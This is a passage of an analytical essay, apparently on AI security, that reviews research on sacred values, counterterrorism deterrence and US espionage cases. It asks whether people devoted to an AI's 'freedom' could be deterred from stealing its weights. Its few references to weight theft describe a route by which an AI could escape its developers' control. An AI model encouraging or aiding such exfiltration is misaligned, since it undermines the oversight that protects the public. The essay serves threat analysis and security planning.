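More recent surveys have found the same combination in other populations. In Gaza in early 2025, after 15 months of war, roughly a fifth of a representative sample were fused with Palestine and held sharia sacred. They were the only group whose average willingness to make sacrifices passed the midpoint of the scale. In Taiwan, 49% of 613 reservists, first responders and others likely to deal directly with an invasion were fused with Taiwan and held democracy sacred. Devoted actors can therefore be common among ordinary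 people who face a threat together, though these results concern willingness to make sacrifices, not reactions to money.

Devoted actors may also care less about whether an act will succeed. Atran's *The Devoted Actor* describes a survey of 650 West Bank settlers in which their estimates of effectiveness helped predict whether they would picket or block streets to resist eviction, but their willingness to use violence did not depend on how effective they thought it would be. If a believer thinks about stealing an AI's weights the way these settlers thought about violence, better security might stop the theft without discouraging the attempt.

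### Stated values and real money

Most of these studies record what people say they would do. Atran concedes this in a 2016 text on the Library of Social Science website but adds that outside observations of behaviour tend to confirm the findings. His example is research on Iranians' attitudes to their country's nuclear programme, but that research also relied on answers to hypothetical deals.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) let 43 adults sell their stated values for real money. Participants first chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, which ranged from whether they drank Coke or Pepsi to whether they would kill an innocent person. For each answer, they then either refused to sell or named a price from $1 to $100. Selling meant signing a document that stated the opposite. A roll of two dice set the offer, and if it was higher than their price,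 they sold the answer for the amount on the dice. Asking for more than an answer was worth to them could therefore only lose them a sale they would have wanted.

On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale, with a range of 8% to 100%. They rarely offered answers about the sanctity of human life. When 28 of them completed a follow-up survey 6 to 14 months later, they still held 96% of the values they had refused to sell. They explained 73% of the answers they had refused to sell in terms of right and wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

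Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to moral judgement and to recalling rules. Statements they were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal areas linked to weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people treat sacred values as rules and do not calculate what they are worth. The scans fit that account but do not prove it, because a brain area can serve several functions and a small study can easily miss activity elsewhere.

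Participants were willing to sell more often in the auction than they had said they would be when the offers were hypothetical. This suggests that surveys overstate how firmly people refuse money. But the hypothetical question asked them to give up a belief or change their behaviour, for instance to disavow God for life, while the auction required only a signature. Signing is easier, which might explain some of the difference.

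The stakes were also tiny. Participants received the average result across all their answers, so selling a single answer for $100 would add only about $1.60 to their earnings. Berns and colleagues argue that raising the $100 limit would have made little difference, because few of the prices people named were close to it. But this is little evidence of what someone who refused to sell in the auction would do for $500,000. The experiment also did not test whether an offer made people more attached to their values.

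### How well the findings have held up

Atran is an author of the peace-deal, Moroccan, Spanish and brain-imaging studies, so these are not independent. When other teams have repeated published work in the social and behavioural sciences, they have confirmed the findings of only about half of the papers. The backfire effect has appeared outside the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but again in research by Atran and his collaborators. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) found in *Emerging sacred values* that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more of deals to end it when the deals included money.

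Outside that group, Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found support for the idea of taboo trade-offs. They reasoned that a sacred value can make a decision easier by ruling out some options, even if the choice is upsetting. In two experiments at the University of Zurich, decision difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns, as they predicted. They did not test whether improving an offer would harden a refusal.

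Material benefits can still appeal to the wider population in the same conflict. In 2025, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reported how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of these to the status quo, and the favourites included practical gains such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, as well as recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. This is compatible with the backfire effect, since the study covered whole populations and not just absolutists, but it suggests that a government would be wrong to assume every material offer will provoke anger.

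Peers can also change how far someone will go for a sacred value. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019) describes an experiment with supporters of an al-Qaeda associate. The researchers counted a value as sacred only if the person refused every material incentive to give it up and resisted social pressure to change their stance. Participants still became less willing to fight and die for these values when they saw ratings that suggested their peers were less willing. So a believer might keep the value but do less for it if others who share the cause disapprove of the act.

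These samples may also be unusual, because some of the studies deliberately sought out people with extreme views. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, does not extend findings about sacred values to all religious or ideological commitments. An engineer who cares about an AI may not hold its freedom sacred in the sense these studies used.

### Threats are a different matter

The evidence that threats backfire is much thinner than the evidence about offers. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues tested both threats and offers. They recruited 1,418 Iranians online, of whom 193 (14%) said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened further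 sanctions if Iran refused.

Reactions to the money and to the sanctions did not differ significantly, so Dehghani and colleagues combined the two versions. People who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the combined versions less than the basic deal and predicted more public anger at them. But this comparison included only about 170 people, spread over three versions of the deal. With so few people in each, the lack of a significant difference between rewards and threats is weak evidence that both backfire, and the money could account for much of the combined effect.

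The approval result also depended on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041). A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for anger was stronger (p = 0.013), but participants were predicting how angry other Iranians would be.

A parallel experiment on nuclear weapons, with 579 people, found no backfire effect. Only 75 held the weapons programme sacred, too few for a reliable test. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy mattered more to national and religious identity. However, the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so the results do not show that people react differently to energy and weapons.

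People can sometimes soften a position when they learn what harm it could do. In *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021), some non-religious Israelis became more open to change when they learned that continuing the conflict could endanger democracy, which they valued. The information was a warning about the consequences of their own side's policy, not a punishment. The result fits the earlier suggestion that believers may listen to an argument that their plan would harm something they care about.

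None of these experiments threatened participants with a personal penalty such as prison. Sanctions affect a whole country rather than just the person who acted, and participants in the Spanish experiment thought about a danger to democracy, not about being punished. A company's announcement that it would delete an AI might provoke a similar defensive reaction in people devoted to that AI. But the experiments don't show how those people would respond to a threat to prosecute anyone who copied the weights. Evidence about that has to come from people who have risked or suffered real punishment.

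## What punishment has done to committed militants

Governments have often responded to militant violence with harsher punishment. In several well-known studies, attacks stayed at the same level or rose afterwards. Criminologists call a rise in violence after repression *backlash*. It is weaker evidence that believers are hard to deter than it seems, because the number of attacks is a poor measure of whether fear of punishment deterred anyone.

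### What a count of attacks can hide

Suppose a region has 100 active militants and the government starts making arrests. The arrests frighten 20 militants into giving up, put 10 in prison and anger 40 other people into joining. The region now has 110 militants, and if each is as active as the original 100 were, attacks go up by 10%, even though the arrests deterred a fifth of the original militants. If the government had instead imprisoned 30 militants without frightening or angering anybody, attacks would have gone down by 30% without any deterrence.

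Most militants belong to an organisation whose leaders decide when to attack. Leaders may call off a campaign because their supporters are tired of it, even if every member is still willing to die. They may also order revenge attacks when many members are afraid. A fall in attacks can therefore come from deterring individuals, deterring the organisation or incapacitation (taking away people's ability to act), and a rise does not rule out any of these.

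### Northern Ireland and the Basque Country

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimated how six British measures affected the risk of new attacks by Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992. Its method resembles that of the earlier hijacking study, which measured the time until the next attempt. *Examining Deterrence and Backlash effects in counterterrorism* (2015) applied the same approach to 1,713 incidents from 1977 to early 2011 involving ETA, an armed group seeking Basque independence.

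| Conflict | Measure | Risk of new attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Internment: the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects | Higher |
| Northern Ireland | Treating jailed militants as ordinary criminals, and making local police responsible for security | Higher |
| Northern Ireland | The killing of three Irish Republican Army (IRA) members in Gibraltar | Higher |
| Northern Ireland | Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops | Lower |
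| Basque Country | A 1978 law that gave police wider powers of arrest and detention | Higher |
| Basque Country | The GAL, secret state-sponsored death squads (1983–87) | Higher |
| Basque Country | French deportations and extraditions of ETA members, from 1984 | Higher |
| Basque Country | A 1986 raid on an ETA arms store in France | No clear change |
| Basque Country | The arrest of ETA's entire leadership in 1992 | No clear change |
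| Basque Country | The 2002 ban on Batasuna, ETA's political wing | No clear change |

The other two British measures had no apparent effect, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. A University of Maryland thesis, *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, examined 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups over the same years. After five of the six measures it tested, at least one group became more active.

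These results are hard to interpret because governments tend to get tougher when violence is already rising. According to The Irish Echo's *Internment and its calamitous fallout*, 31 people had died in the conflict in 1971 before internment began on 9 August. Another 35 died by the end of that month and 150 more by the end of the year. Internment may well have caused many of those deaths, but the death toll alone cannot show how many people would have died without it. Spain's 1978 law also came while ETA's attacks were increasing quickly. The Basque study adjusts for how close together recent attacks had been, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

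The French extraditions show how a measure can provoke an organisation and still weaken it. France had long been a refuge for ETA members. In the three years after it began to deport and extradite them, the estimated risk of a new attack was between 8% and 49% higher than in the rest of the study period. The GAL killings overlapped with the extraditions, so the study could not separate the two effects. Part of the increase came from about 50 attacks on French interests in Spain, such as car makers and supermarkets. ETA's retaliation against France does not mean that its members were unafraid of extradition. But experts count French cooperation among the main reasons for ETA's long decline.

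Fewer attacks seemed to follow the leadership's arrest in 1992, but the estimated effect was not statistically significant. Attacks were already becoming less frequent, and there were too few of them for the model to detect a real change reliably.

Operation Motorman was the only measure in either study that significantly reduced the risk of attacks. LaFree and colleagues treat a fall in risk as support for deterrence, but 30,000 troops can also stop attacks physically, whether or not militants fear punishment. The operation took place in the summer of 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict, so some of the fall might have happened without it.

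### Repression and concessions in Israel

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) write in *Moving Beyond Deterrence* that punishment might work poorly on militants because a penalty usually falls on one person, while that person expects an attack to benefit a whole movement. They suggest that governments should also make it more worthwhile to refrain from violence, and they tested both approaches with records from Israel.

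Dugan and Chenoweth used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli government actions towards Palestinians and other groups. Research assistants checked every result by hand and corrected errors in about 30% of them, which left 6,070 actions between June 1987 and December 2004. Each action received a score from 1, for a full concession, to 7, for deadly force. Lifting a curfew or meeting for talks counted as conciliatory, while arrests, demolitions and missile strikes counted as repressive. Dugan and Chenoweth then compared the number of actions each month with the number of Palestinian attacks the following month, adjusting for attacks in the previous four months. The data included 1,208 attacks.

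Repressive actions were not followed by significantly fewer attacks in any of the three periods studied. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, each additional repressive action in a month was followed by about 2% more attacks the next month, and each additional conciliatory action by about 5% fewer.

The link between concessions and violence was less simple in the earlier periods. During the First Intifada, which began in 1987, and the years of negotiation that followed, a few conciliatory actions in a month tended to precede more attacks, and only a larger number tended to precede fewer attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that Palestinians may have doubted the sincerity of a few isolated gestures, or that such gestures may have encouraged militants to push for more. Gestures towards Palestinians in general also seemed to work better than concessions to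 known militants, such as releasing prisoners.

Suicide bombing was most common during the Second Intifada, when religious groups such as Hamas carried out most of the attacks. If those groups had been indifferent to incentives, concessions should have made little difference. Dugan and Chenoweth think the groups were responding to Palestinian public opinion because they depended on the public for recruits, money and shelter.

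The study cannot establish that the concessions caused the fall. Israel may, for example, have made more concessions when it had reason to expect calm. Israel took at least one repressive action in every month of the data, so the study can test whether *more* punishment reduces attacks, but it can't show what would happen if attackers faced no punishment.

### House demolitions and suicide attacks

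No court can punish a suicide bomber who succeeds, so Israel threatened to demolish the family's home. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) examines whether this worked. Between October 2000 and December 2005, the Israeli army carried out 628 punitive demolitions of the homes of suicide attackers and of people suspected or convicted of involvement in violence. Over the same period, Israel recorded 150 Palestinian suicide attackers.

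Benmelech and colleagues compared each of 16 districts with itself over time, allowing for yearly changes that affected all of them. They did this because violent districts had more attackers and more demolitions, so a simple comparison between districts would make demolitions look harmful. One additional punitive demolition was followed by about 6% fewer suicide attackers from that district in the next month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was followed by 11.7% fewer.

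In absolute terms, the effect was small. An average district produced about one suicide attacker every seven months. At that rate, a 6% reduction lasting a month would mean one fewer attacker for roughly every 110 demolitions, though fewer demolitions would be needed in the most violent districts. The effect was clear only in the first month and then faded. Demolitions in one district had no significant effect on the number of attackers from others, which is odd if demolitions deterred people by informing them of a policy that applied everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that potential attackers may be short-sighted, or that seeing a ruined house every day may humiliate people into passivity.

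Incapacitation could also explain part of the fall. The army needed good intelligence to find a militant's home, and the same intelligence could have helped it arrest the rest of a cell. Benmelech and colleagues therefore left out houses that the army demolished in direct response to a recent suicide attack, when other military activity was also likely. The estimated effect barely changed, which supports deterrence as the explanation. But they had no district-level arrest figures, so they could not rule out incapacitation entirely.

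The demolitions may also have influenced relatives more than attackers. Udi Shani, the general who led an army committee on the policy, recalled in an interview with The New Republic that most of the military and security professionals wanted to continue it because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. A parent who calls the army to save the house stops an attack without changing the attacker's mind. The committee still opposed the policy, partly for moral reasons and partly because of public relations. It had not studied whether the demolitions worked.

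The moral objection to demolitions is that they punish people for what a relative has done. About 4,000 people lived in the homes that the army destroyed as punishment. Human rights organisations told Israel's Supreme Court that the policy was a war crime. The Fourth Geneva Convention supports their case, because it forbids an occupying state to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israel argued that its demolitions fell under that exception, and the court repeatedly declined to intervene. Even if the estimates are right, they suggest only that some people who are ready to die still care what happens to their families, which does not justify threatening innocent people.

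Israel also destroyed houses because of where they stood, for example near a border or overlooking a road. These *precautionary* demolitions had nothing to do with what the owners had done. An increase of about eight demolished houses, a typical variation, was followed by 48.7% more suicide attackers from the district. That estimate leaves out Rafah, a town in Gaza where the army demolished hundreds of houses in 2004. With Rafah included, the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

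In *When Deterrence Backfires*, Freedman and Klor (2022) looked for the reason in 25 opinion polls of about 1,200 Palestinians each. Palestinians became more radical after precautionary demolitions but not after punitive ones, and attacks then increased in the districts where opinion had become more radical. Freedman and Klor think Palestinians saw punitive demolitions as aimed at militants and precautionary ones as collective punishment, although innocent relatives lost their homes in both. Klor worked on both studies, and they use the same demolition records, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

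Indiscriminate force does not always lead to backlash. Dugan and Chenoweth cite research by Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks in Chechnya fell by about 24% over three months after indiscriminate state violence. Angry civilians may be too frightened, or have too few resources, to fight back.

### Personal rewards

Simon Perry and Badi Hasisi argue that jihadist suicide bombers expect personal rewards, such as a place in paradise, fame and honour, or support for their families, and so may be less selfless than they seem. On this view, the bombers are more like paid helpers than their willingness to die suggests, and a government could deter them by taking the rewards away.

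A government can block payments to a bomber's family, and a community can refuse to honour the bomber, but neither can take away the paradise the bomber expects. A cleric might persuade a believer that an attack would not earn paradise, but that would change the person's beliefs, not the penalty. Better security does not reduce a reward the bomber expects merely for attempting an attack.

Personal rewards are also difficult to distinguish from devotion. A bomber may want honour, but the community gives it only to those it believes died for the cause. The demolition results fit Perry and Hasisi's account if bombers want their families to benefit, but they fit just as well with bombers being sincere believers who also love their parents.

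### What released prisoners do

Researchers can study individuals more directly by following people after their release from prison. Omi Hodwitz in the United States and Thomas Renard in Belgium have found that people convicted of terrorism reoffend at low rates, well below those for ordinary crime. If strong belief in a cause made people immune to punishment, many more of them should have gone back to violence.

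The low reoffending rates among released militants could have causes other than deterrence. Courts give the most dangerous offenders the longest sentences, so those already released may have been less committed to begin with. Many terrorism convictions are for sending money or trying to travel to a conflict rather than for attacks. Police may watch former prisoners closely. Some prisoners will have lost faith in the cause, and others will have no group to return to because it no longer exists. Militants may also need weapons, contacts and an organisation before they can reoffend, while a burglar can break into another house the day after release. Reoffending figures also miss anyone who helps a group again without getting caught.

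Some imprisoned militants have accepted incentives to break with their groups. Dugan and Chenoweth mention that Spain pardoned ETA prisoners who publicly renounced the organisation and its violence, and that Italy was lenient towards members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, whose information led to the arrest of others. These offers may have appealed mainly to people who already had doubts. Even so, people who once took up arms for a cause will not necessarily refuse every later offer.

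### Organisations and their supporters

An organisation may have more to lose than its members. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest deterring a group by threatening its political aims. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. Its members might accept death, but Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the group was wary of working with al-Qaeda's allies because its leaders had reason to fear that this would bring in the United States and ruin their chances of self-rule.

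A threat of this kind gives the group no reason to hold back if the government plans to destroy it anyway. The threat also works only if the group has an aim that the government can help or obstruct, and leaders who can control the members. A group that wants to bring about the end of the world would be much harder to influence than one that wants a regional parliament.

Organisations can also respond to a threat by changing their methods. Dugan and Chenoweth cite work by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that other kinds of hostage-taking rose after metal detectors reduced hijackings. Militants had not become less violent overall.

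The people who finance, house and supply a group may be easier to deter than its attackers. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that people in different roles in a terrorist network are not all equally willing to suffer. A businessman who sends money may believe in the cause as sincerely as a bomber does, but value his liberty more and have a company, a reputation and a family that he does not want to lose.

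A plot can fail if just one of these people withdraws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it needs four people, none of them replaceable, and that each independently has a 70% chance of going through with it. The chance that all four do is 24%. If a threat to freeze the financier's assets reduces his chance to 20%, the chance for the whole plot falls to about 7%, even though the threat doesn't affect the other three. A group that can easily find another financier would lose much less. Someone who can carry out the whole plan alone is not exposed to this kind of pressure.

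Supporters can also influence a group without any threat from the government. ASALA, an Armenian terrorist group, quickly reduced its attacks after it lost the support of the Armenian diaspora, according to research that Dugan and Chenoweth cite. But harsh measures that hit both supporters and bystanders could give people who were ready to abandon a group a reason to stay with it.

### Harder to deter or impossible to deter

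Studies of the conflicts in Northern Ireland, the Basque Country and Israel moderately support the claim that believers are harder to deter. More repression usually failed to reduce attacks, even when it brought the risk of prison or death. But these studies did not compare militants with people who broke the law for money under the same threat. The study of hijackings separated terrorists from other offenders, and it supports the claim more directly.

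Ordinary offenders also respond to punishment in some of the ways that seem particular to believers. Nagin's review found that lengthening already long sentences deters few people of any kind. Criminologists have also found that people sometimes become defiant when they consider their punishment unfair, whether or not they have a political cause. Backlash may therefore depend as much on how a government punishes as on what the offender believes.

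The evidence suggests that committed people can still be deterred to some degree. Suicide attacks fell after punitive demolitions, at least for a month, and religious groups that were using suicide bombers carried out fewer attacks after concessions. Records of attacks also omit the people whom the threat of punishment stopped. There may be many of them, even among those who share a bomber's beliefs, since many people in Atran's surveys who held a value sacred were still unwilling to go to prison or die for it.

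## How paid and committed spies have been caught

Spying allows a more direct comparison than militancy, because people have spied both for money and for a cause under the same laws and threat of prison. Among Americans known to have spied or tried to, 45% of those who acted only for money were stopped before they had passed on anything, compared with 8% of those who acted only out of loyalty to another country or cause. Part of the gap arises because many of those who wanted money were young soldiers who knew little about how to spy. But unpaid believers also have no unexplained money, which is a useful clue for investigators.

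### Spies stopped at the first attempt

The Defense Personnel Security Research Center, a research unit of the US Department of Defense, keeps a database of Americans who committed or attempted espionage, drawn from public sources such as press reports and court papers. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analysed 150 of these cases, including people who defected, died or made a deal before trial, if the evidence against them was clear. The authorities intercepted 39 of the 150 before they passed on any information.

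Herbig and Wiskoff found that 84 people each had a single motive. *Divided loyalties* means putting another country or cause before one's own, and *disgruntlement* usually means resentment at work. Dividing their counts gives the share of people with each motive whom the authorities intercepted.

| Only motive | Intercepted | Passed information | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 21 | 26 | 45% |
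| Divided loyalties | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Disgruntlement | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Wish to please someone | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Coercion | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If motive made no difference, a gap as large as the one between money and divided loyalties would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But one more interception among the 13 people with divided loyalties would have made the result statistically insignificant. The gap is similar when people with several motives are included. The authorities intercepted 34 of the 104 people whose motives included money (33%) and 2 of the 33 whose motives included divided loyalties (6%). Some people are in both groups.

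The gap may have arisen because people who wanted only money were unusually easy to catch, while believers were no harder to catch than the rest. In the other rows of the table, the authorities intercepted four of the 24 people (17%) who acted only from disgruntlement, coercion, a wish to please or a love of thrills. With so few cases, that is not clearly different from the 8% for believers.

### Other differences between the groups

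Of the 47 people who spied only for money, 38 were in the armed forces, while 11 of the 13 who acted only from divided loyalties were civilians. The authorities intercepted 37% of all military spies but only 16% of civilians, so some of the gap in interceptions between the two groups may come from their jobs. Herbig and Wiskoff's tables do not break interceptions down by motive and employer together, so they cannot be used to compare soldiers who spied for money with soldiers who had divided loyalties.

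The people the authorities intercepted had a median age of 24, and many acted on impulse. Michael Tobias, a sailor, stole cryptographic code cards, then telephoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell them back. Bruce Ott, an airman with heavy debts, contacted the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and then tried to hand documents to FBI agents he thought were Soviets. Some volunteers did not know that the FBI routinely watched the Soviet embassy. Several of the people with divided loyalties were helping countries such as South Africa, Egypt or Taiwan, whose embassies the FBI may have watched less closely.

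The decade also mattered, since about three quarters of the interceptions took place in the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) extended the database to 209 people and compared them by the date they began. Of the 68 who began before 1980, 30 spied only or mainly for money, but the authorities intercepted only about six of the 68. Even if all six were among the 30 who spied for money, the interception rate for that group would be about 20%, far below the 45% in the earlier comparison.

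Recruitment cannot explain the gap, although recruited spies were much more likely to succeed. Of the 54 people whom a foreign service, relative or friend had recruited, 51 managed to pass information. Recruiters often assess people before approaching them and help them afterwards, whereas a volunteer has to find a buyer alone. But volunteers made up almost the same share of both groups, 30 of the 47 people who acted only for money and 8 of the 13 with divided loyalties. Only three of the 39 people intercepted were recruits. So among volunteers, the authorities intercepted at least 18 of the 30 who wanted only money and at most one of the eight with divided loyalties.

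The label "divided loyalties" also covers more than conviction, because Herbig and Wiskoff could not reliably separate national ties from political causes and put both in one category. It includes Karl Koecher, a communist but also a professional, who worked inside the CIA for Czechoslovakia's intelligence service, and Thomas Dolce, a civilian analyst who gave South Africa at least 40 secret documents because he supported the country and meant to live there. Someone who steals an AI's weights because they believe the AI deserves freedom would have no homeland to serve and probably no training as a spy.

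The database also leaves out undiscovered spies. They presumably did pass information, so adding them would lower the interception rate for both groups. Lowering the rate for spies who acted only for money to 8% would take 226 undiscovered spies of that kind and no undiscovered believers. That seems unlikely, so the gap in early interceptions is probably real. But we can't tell from the database which group more often escapes detection altogether, and that matters at least as much for deterrence.

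### Motives and pay since 1947

Herbig's 209 cases run to 2015. They include some offences beyond ordinary spying, such as leaking to the press, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, exporting illegally and stealing trade secrets.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money the only or main motive | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) |
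| Divided loyalties the only or main motive | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |
| Intercepted before passing information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Received no payment, where known | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Received $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Divided loyalties now motivate spies almost as often as money does. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication have helped people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. The broader range of offences also contributed to the change.

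Of the 94 spies who were never paid, 46 were caught before anyone could pay them, and only 24 went unpaid because they acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek money. Divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 52 people in total, so more than half of these were paid, were caught too early to be paid, or left no clear record of payment.

Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, was one of the unpaid spies. Between 1979 and 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents, which an Israeli official photographed in Kadish's basement. The official also handled Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, and fled to Israel when the FBI arrested Pollard in 1985. The FBI did not arrest Kadish until 2008, when he had been retired for 18 years. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent for Israel, and a judge fined him $50,000 but did not send him to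 prison. Kadish took no money for the documents, though Herbig mentions hints that somebody quietly looked after him in retirement.

Kadish's case suggests that a spy without a money trail can stay hidden for a very long time, but the figures for the whole database do not confirm this. As divided loyalties became more common, the share of spying careers that lasted five years or more fell from 37% to 18%. Counterintelligence may have improved enough to outweigh any advantage that believers had. The fall is also smaller than it looks, because some people who began after 1990 may still have been spying unnoticed when Herbig collected the data.

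### How investigators find spies

Public sources on Herbig's 209 people mention methods of detection 258 times, since some cases involved more than one. Surveillance accounts for 32% of these mentions, tips for 28%, confessions for 9%, and telephone taps and offers to sell information for 7% each. The rest include captured documents, suspicious polygraph results and financial analysis of people already under suspicion. Herbig warns that many details are missing and that the authorities may have altered others to protect their sources. Surveillance is rarely the first clue, since investigators need a reason to start watching someone. Herbig does not break the methods down by motive.

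Paid spies often spend more than they seem able to afford, which is a clue that unpaid spies do not leave. In the 2002 data, about half of the 84 people whose only or main motive was money did this. Six bought new homes, 14 bought vehicles and 20 spent lavishly on other things. Herbert Boeckenhaupt, an Air Force sergeant who sold codes to the Soviet Union, bought a series of sports cars. In the larger database, Herbig found reports of unexplained affluence in 44 of the 209 cases.

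These figures overstate how useful the clue was at the time. Colleagues often remember a new car only after an arrest, and they are reluctant to report one another. Some paid spies spend carefully, and others received only a few hundred dollars. Spies who use the money to pay off debts may show no visible change in spending.

Debt can be a warning sign before the spying begins. A third of the people in Herbig's database had trouble with debt, and US security vetting looks for financial problems. A believer with tidy finances would pass that part of the check. But the check doesn't identify many future spies, because debt is common and espionage is rare. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had at least one problem that vetting looks for, but they add that such problems are too common among people with security clearances to predict who will spy.

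Spies who start out of conviction may later leave a money trail. Seventeen people in the 2002 data admitted that they had begun for another reason and carried on for the money. Handlers encourage this by pressing new spies to accept payment early, even those who say they don't want it. Larry Wu-tai Chin began helping the Chinese Communists as an idealistic student in the 1940s, later joined the CIA, and made a fortune by investing his spying income in property. Despite his large income, he spied for 33 years before he was caught.

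### Exposure from the receiving side

Any spy can be exposed through the recipient of the information, who may keep records, employ a traitor or be an undercover agent. None of these risks depends directly on the spy's motive. Herbig's list of detection methods has no separate category for sources inside foreign intelligence services, so it doesn't show how often such sources expose American spies. Herbig may have counted some of these cases as tips, and the authorities have good reason to keep others secret.

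This kind of exposure has caught individual spies with very different motives. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow largely out of resentment towards the FBI, was identified by his former Soviet handler, who had begun working for the Americans. The FBI noticed Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who spied for China mainly for money, because his name was in another Chinese agent's address book. Hassan Abujihaad, a US sailor who supported violent jihad, sent a plan of his battle group's movements to the publishers of a jihadist website. Police found the plan on a floppy disk when they raided the London home of the site's founder.

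Even the two people with divided loyalties whom the authorities intercepted seem to have been caught through their contacts, so refusing payment would not have protected either of them. Otto Gilbert was working for Hungary, but the man he dealt with was a double agent for the FBI. Charles Anzalone, a Marine, told a man he mistook for a Soviet agent that he was half Native American and resented how the United States had treated Native Americans.

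Unpaid spies leave no money trail, which might make them harder to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source on the side receiving the secrets has a 3% chance of exposing any spy in a given year, and that a paid spy's spending adds a separate 5% chance. After ten years, the authorities would have caught about 26% of the unpaid spies and 56% of the paid ones. The same prison sentence would therefore deter the unpaid spies less, even if they feared prison just as much. But their risk grows the longer they spy, and a believer who went on for 20 years would have a 46% chance of being exposed by such a source alone.

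The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent and that paid and unpaid spies otherwise behave alike. Their behavior may differ, though, because a paid spy has to arrange to receive the money, which can mean extra meetings, while a believer may talk more about the cause.

### Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow to pay off about $50,000 of debt. He reportedly received up to $2.5 million over nine years, until the FBI arrested him in 1994. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar, which was hard to explain on a government salary. His case is the standard example of a visible money trail, but it also shows that such a trail can exist for years without leading to an arrest. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, also received more than $600,000 from Moscow and spied on and off for over 20 years.

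Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed to help Cuba in December 1984 and did so until her arrest in September 2001. The main public account of how she went undetected is the Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Montes thought US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unjust. A fellow student who was working for Cuba noticed her views and introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer. Montes lived alone in a modest flat and later said she would have refused any offer of pay. The inspector general found no credible evidence that she had received anything like the sums paid to Ames and Hanssen.

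Her working methods also left little evidence. Guards at the DIA searched bags at random, so she took no documents home, but memorised what she read and wrote it down afterwards. She believed the agency could trace her computer searches, so she looked up only subjects her job could explain, and she refused to collect information outside her field. She met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants near metro stations. A paid spy could be just as careful, but one who earned more for delivering more would have had a reason to take greater risks.

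In debriefings after her arrest, Montes still maintained that she had had a moral obligation to act and had been doing something right. In a 2004 prison interview, she said she had noticed someone following her in the week before her arrest but had not fled because she could not give up on the people she was helping. She may have been flattering herself, but if her account is true, even an immediate risk of prison did not make her run.

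### The warnings about Montes

The DIA had warnings about Montes, but none involved money. Before she joined in 1985, the agency did not give her the polygraph test or psychological assessment that the CIA and the National Security Agency would have given. DoD OIG reports that she knew there would be no polygraph. During a background check the following year, an investigator asked about her loyalty after an official raised her opposition to US policy in Nicaragua. She replied that citizens had a right to disagree with their government. The check also raised concerns about false information and her trustworthiness, but officials could not agree whether this was a security or a personnel problem, and they took no formal action.

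In 1991 Montes admitted that she had given false information about her past when she applied for the job. A reviewer noted that she tended to "twist the truth" to suit herself, but thought the agency was unlikely to act on a six-year-old deception. The DIA renewed her access to secret material. She later beat a polygraph test and kept receiving promotions and awards.

A colleague gave the most direct warning about Montes in April 1996. Two months earlier, Cuba had shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. Montes had arranged a meeting, held the day before the shootdown, between US officials and a delegation that had just visited Cuba. A member of the delegation's organisation then told the press that the US government shared the blame for the shootdown. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned all this with Montes's help to influence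 American opinion. He had also heard that she left the Pentagon early during the crisis, visibly upset after a telephone call.

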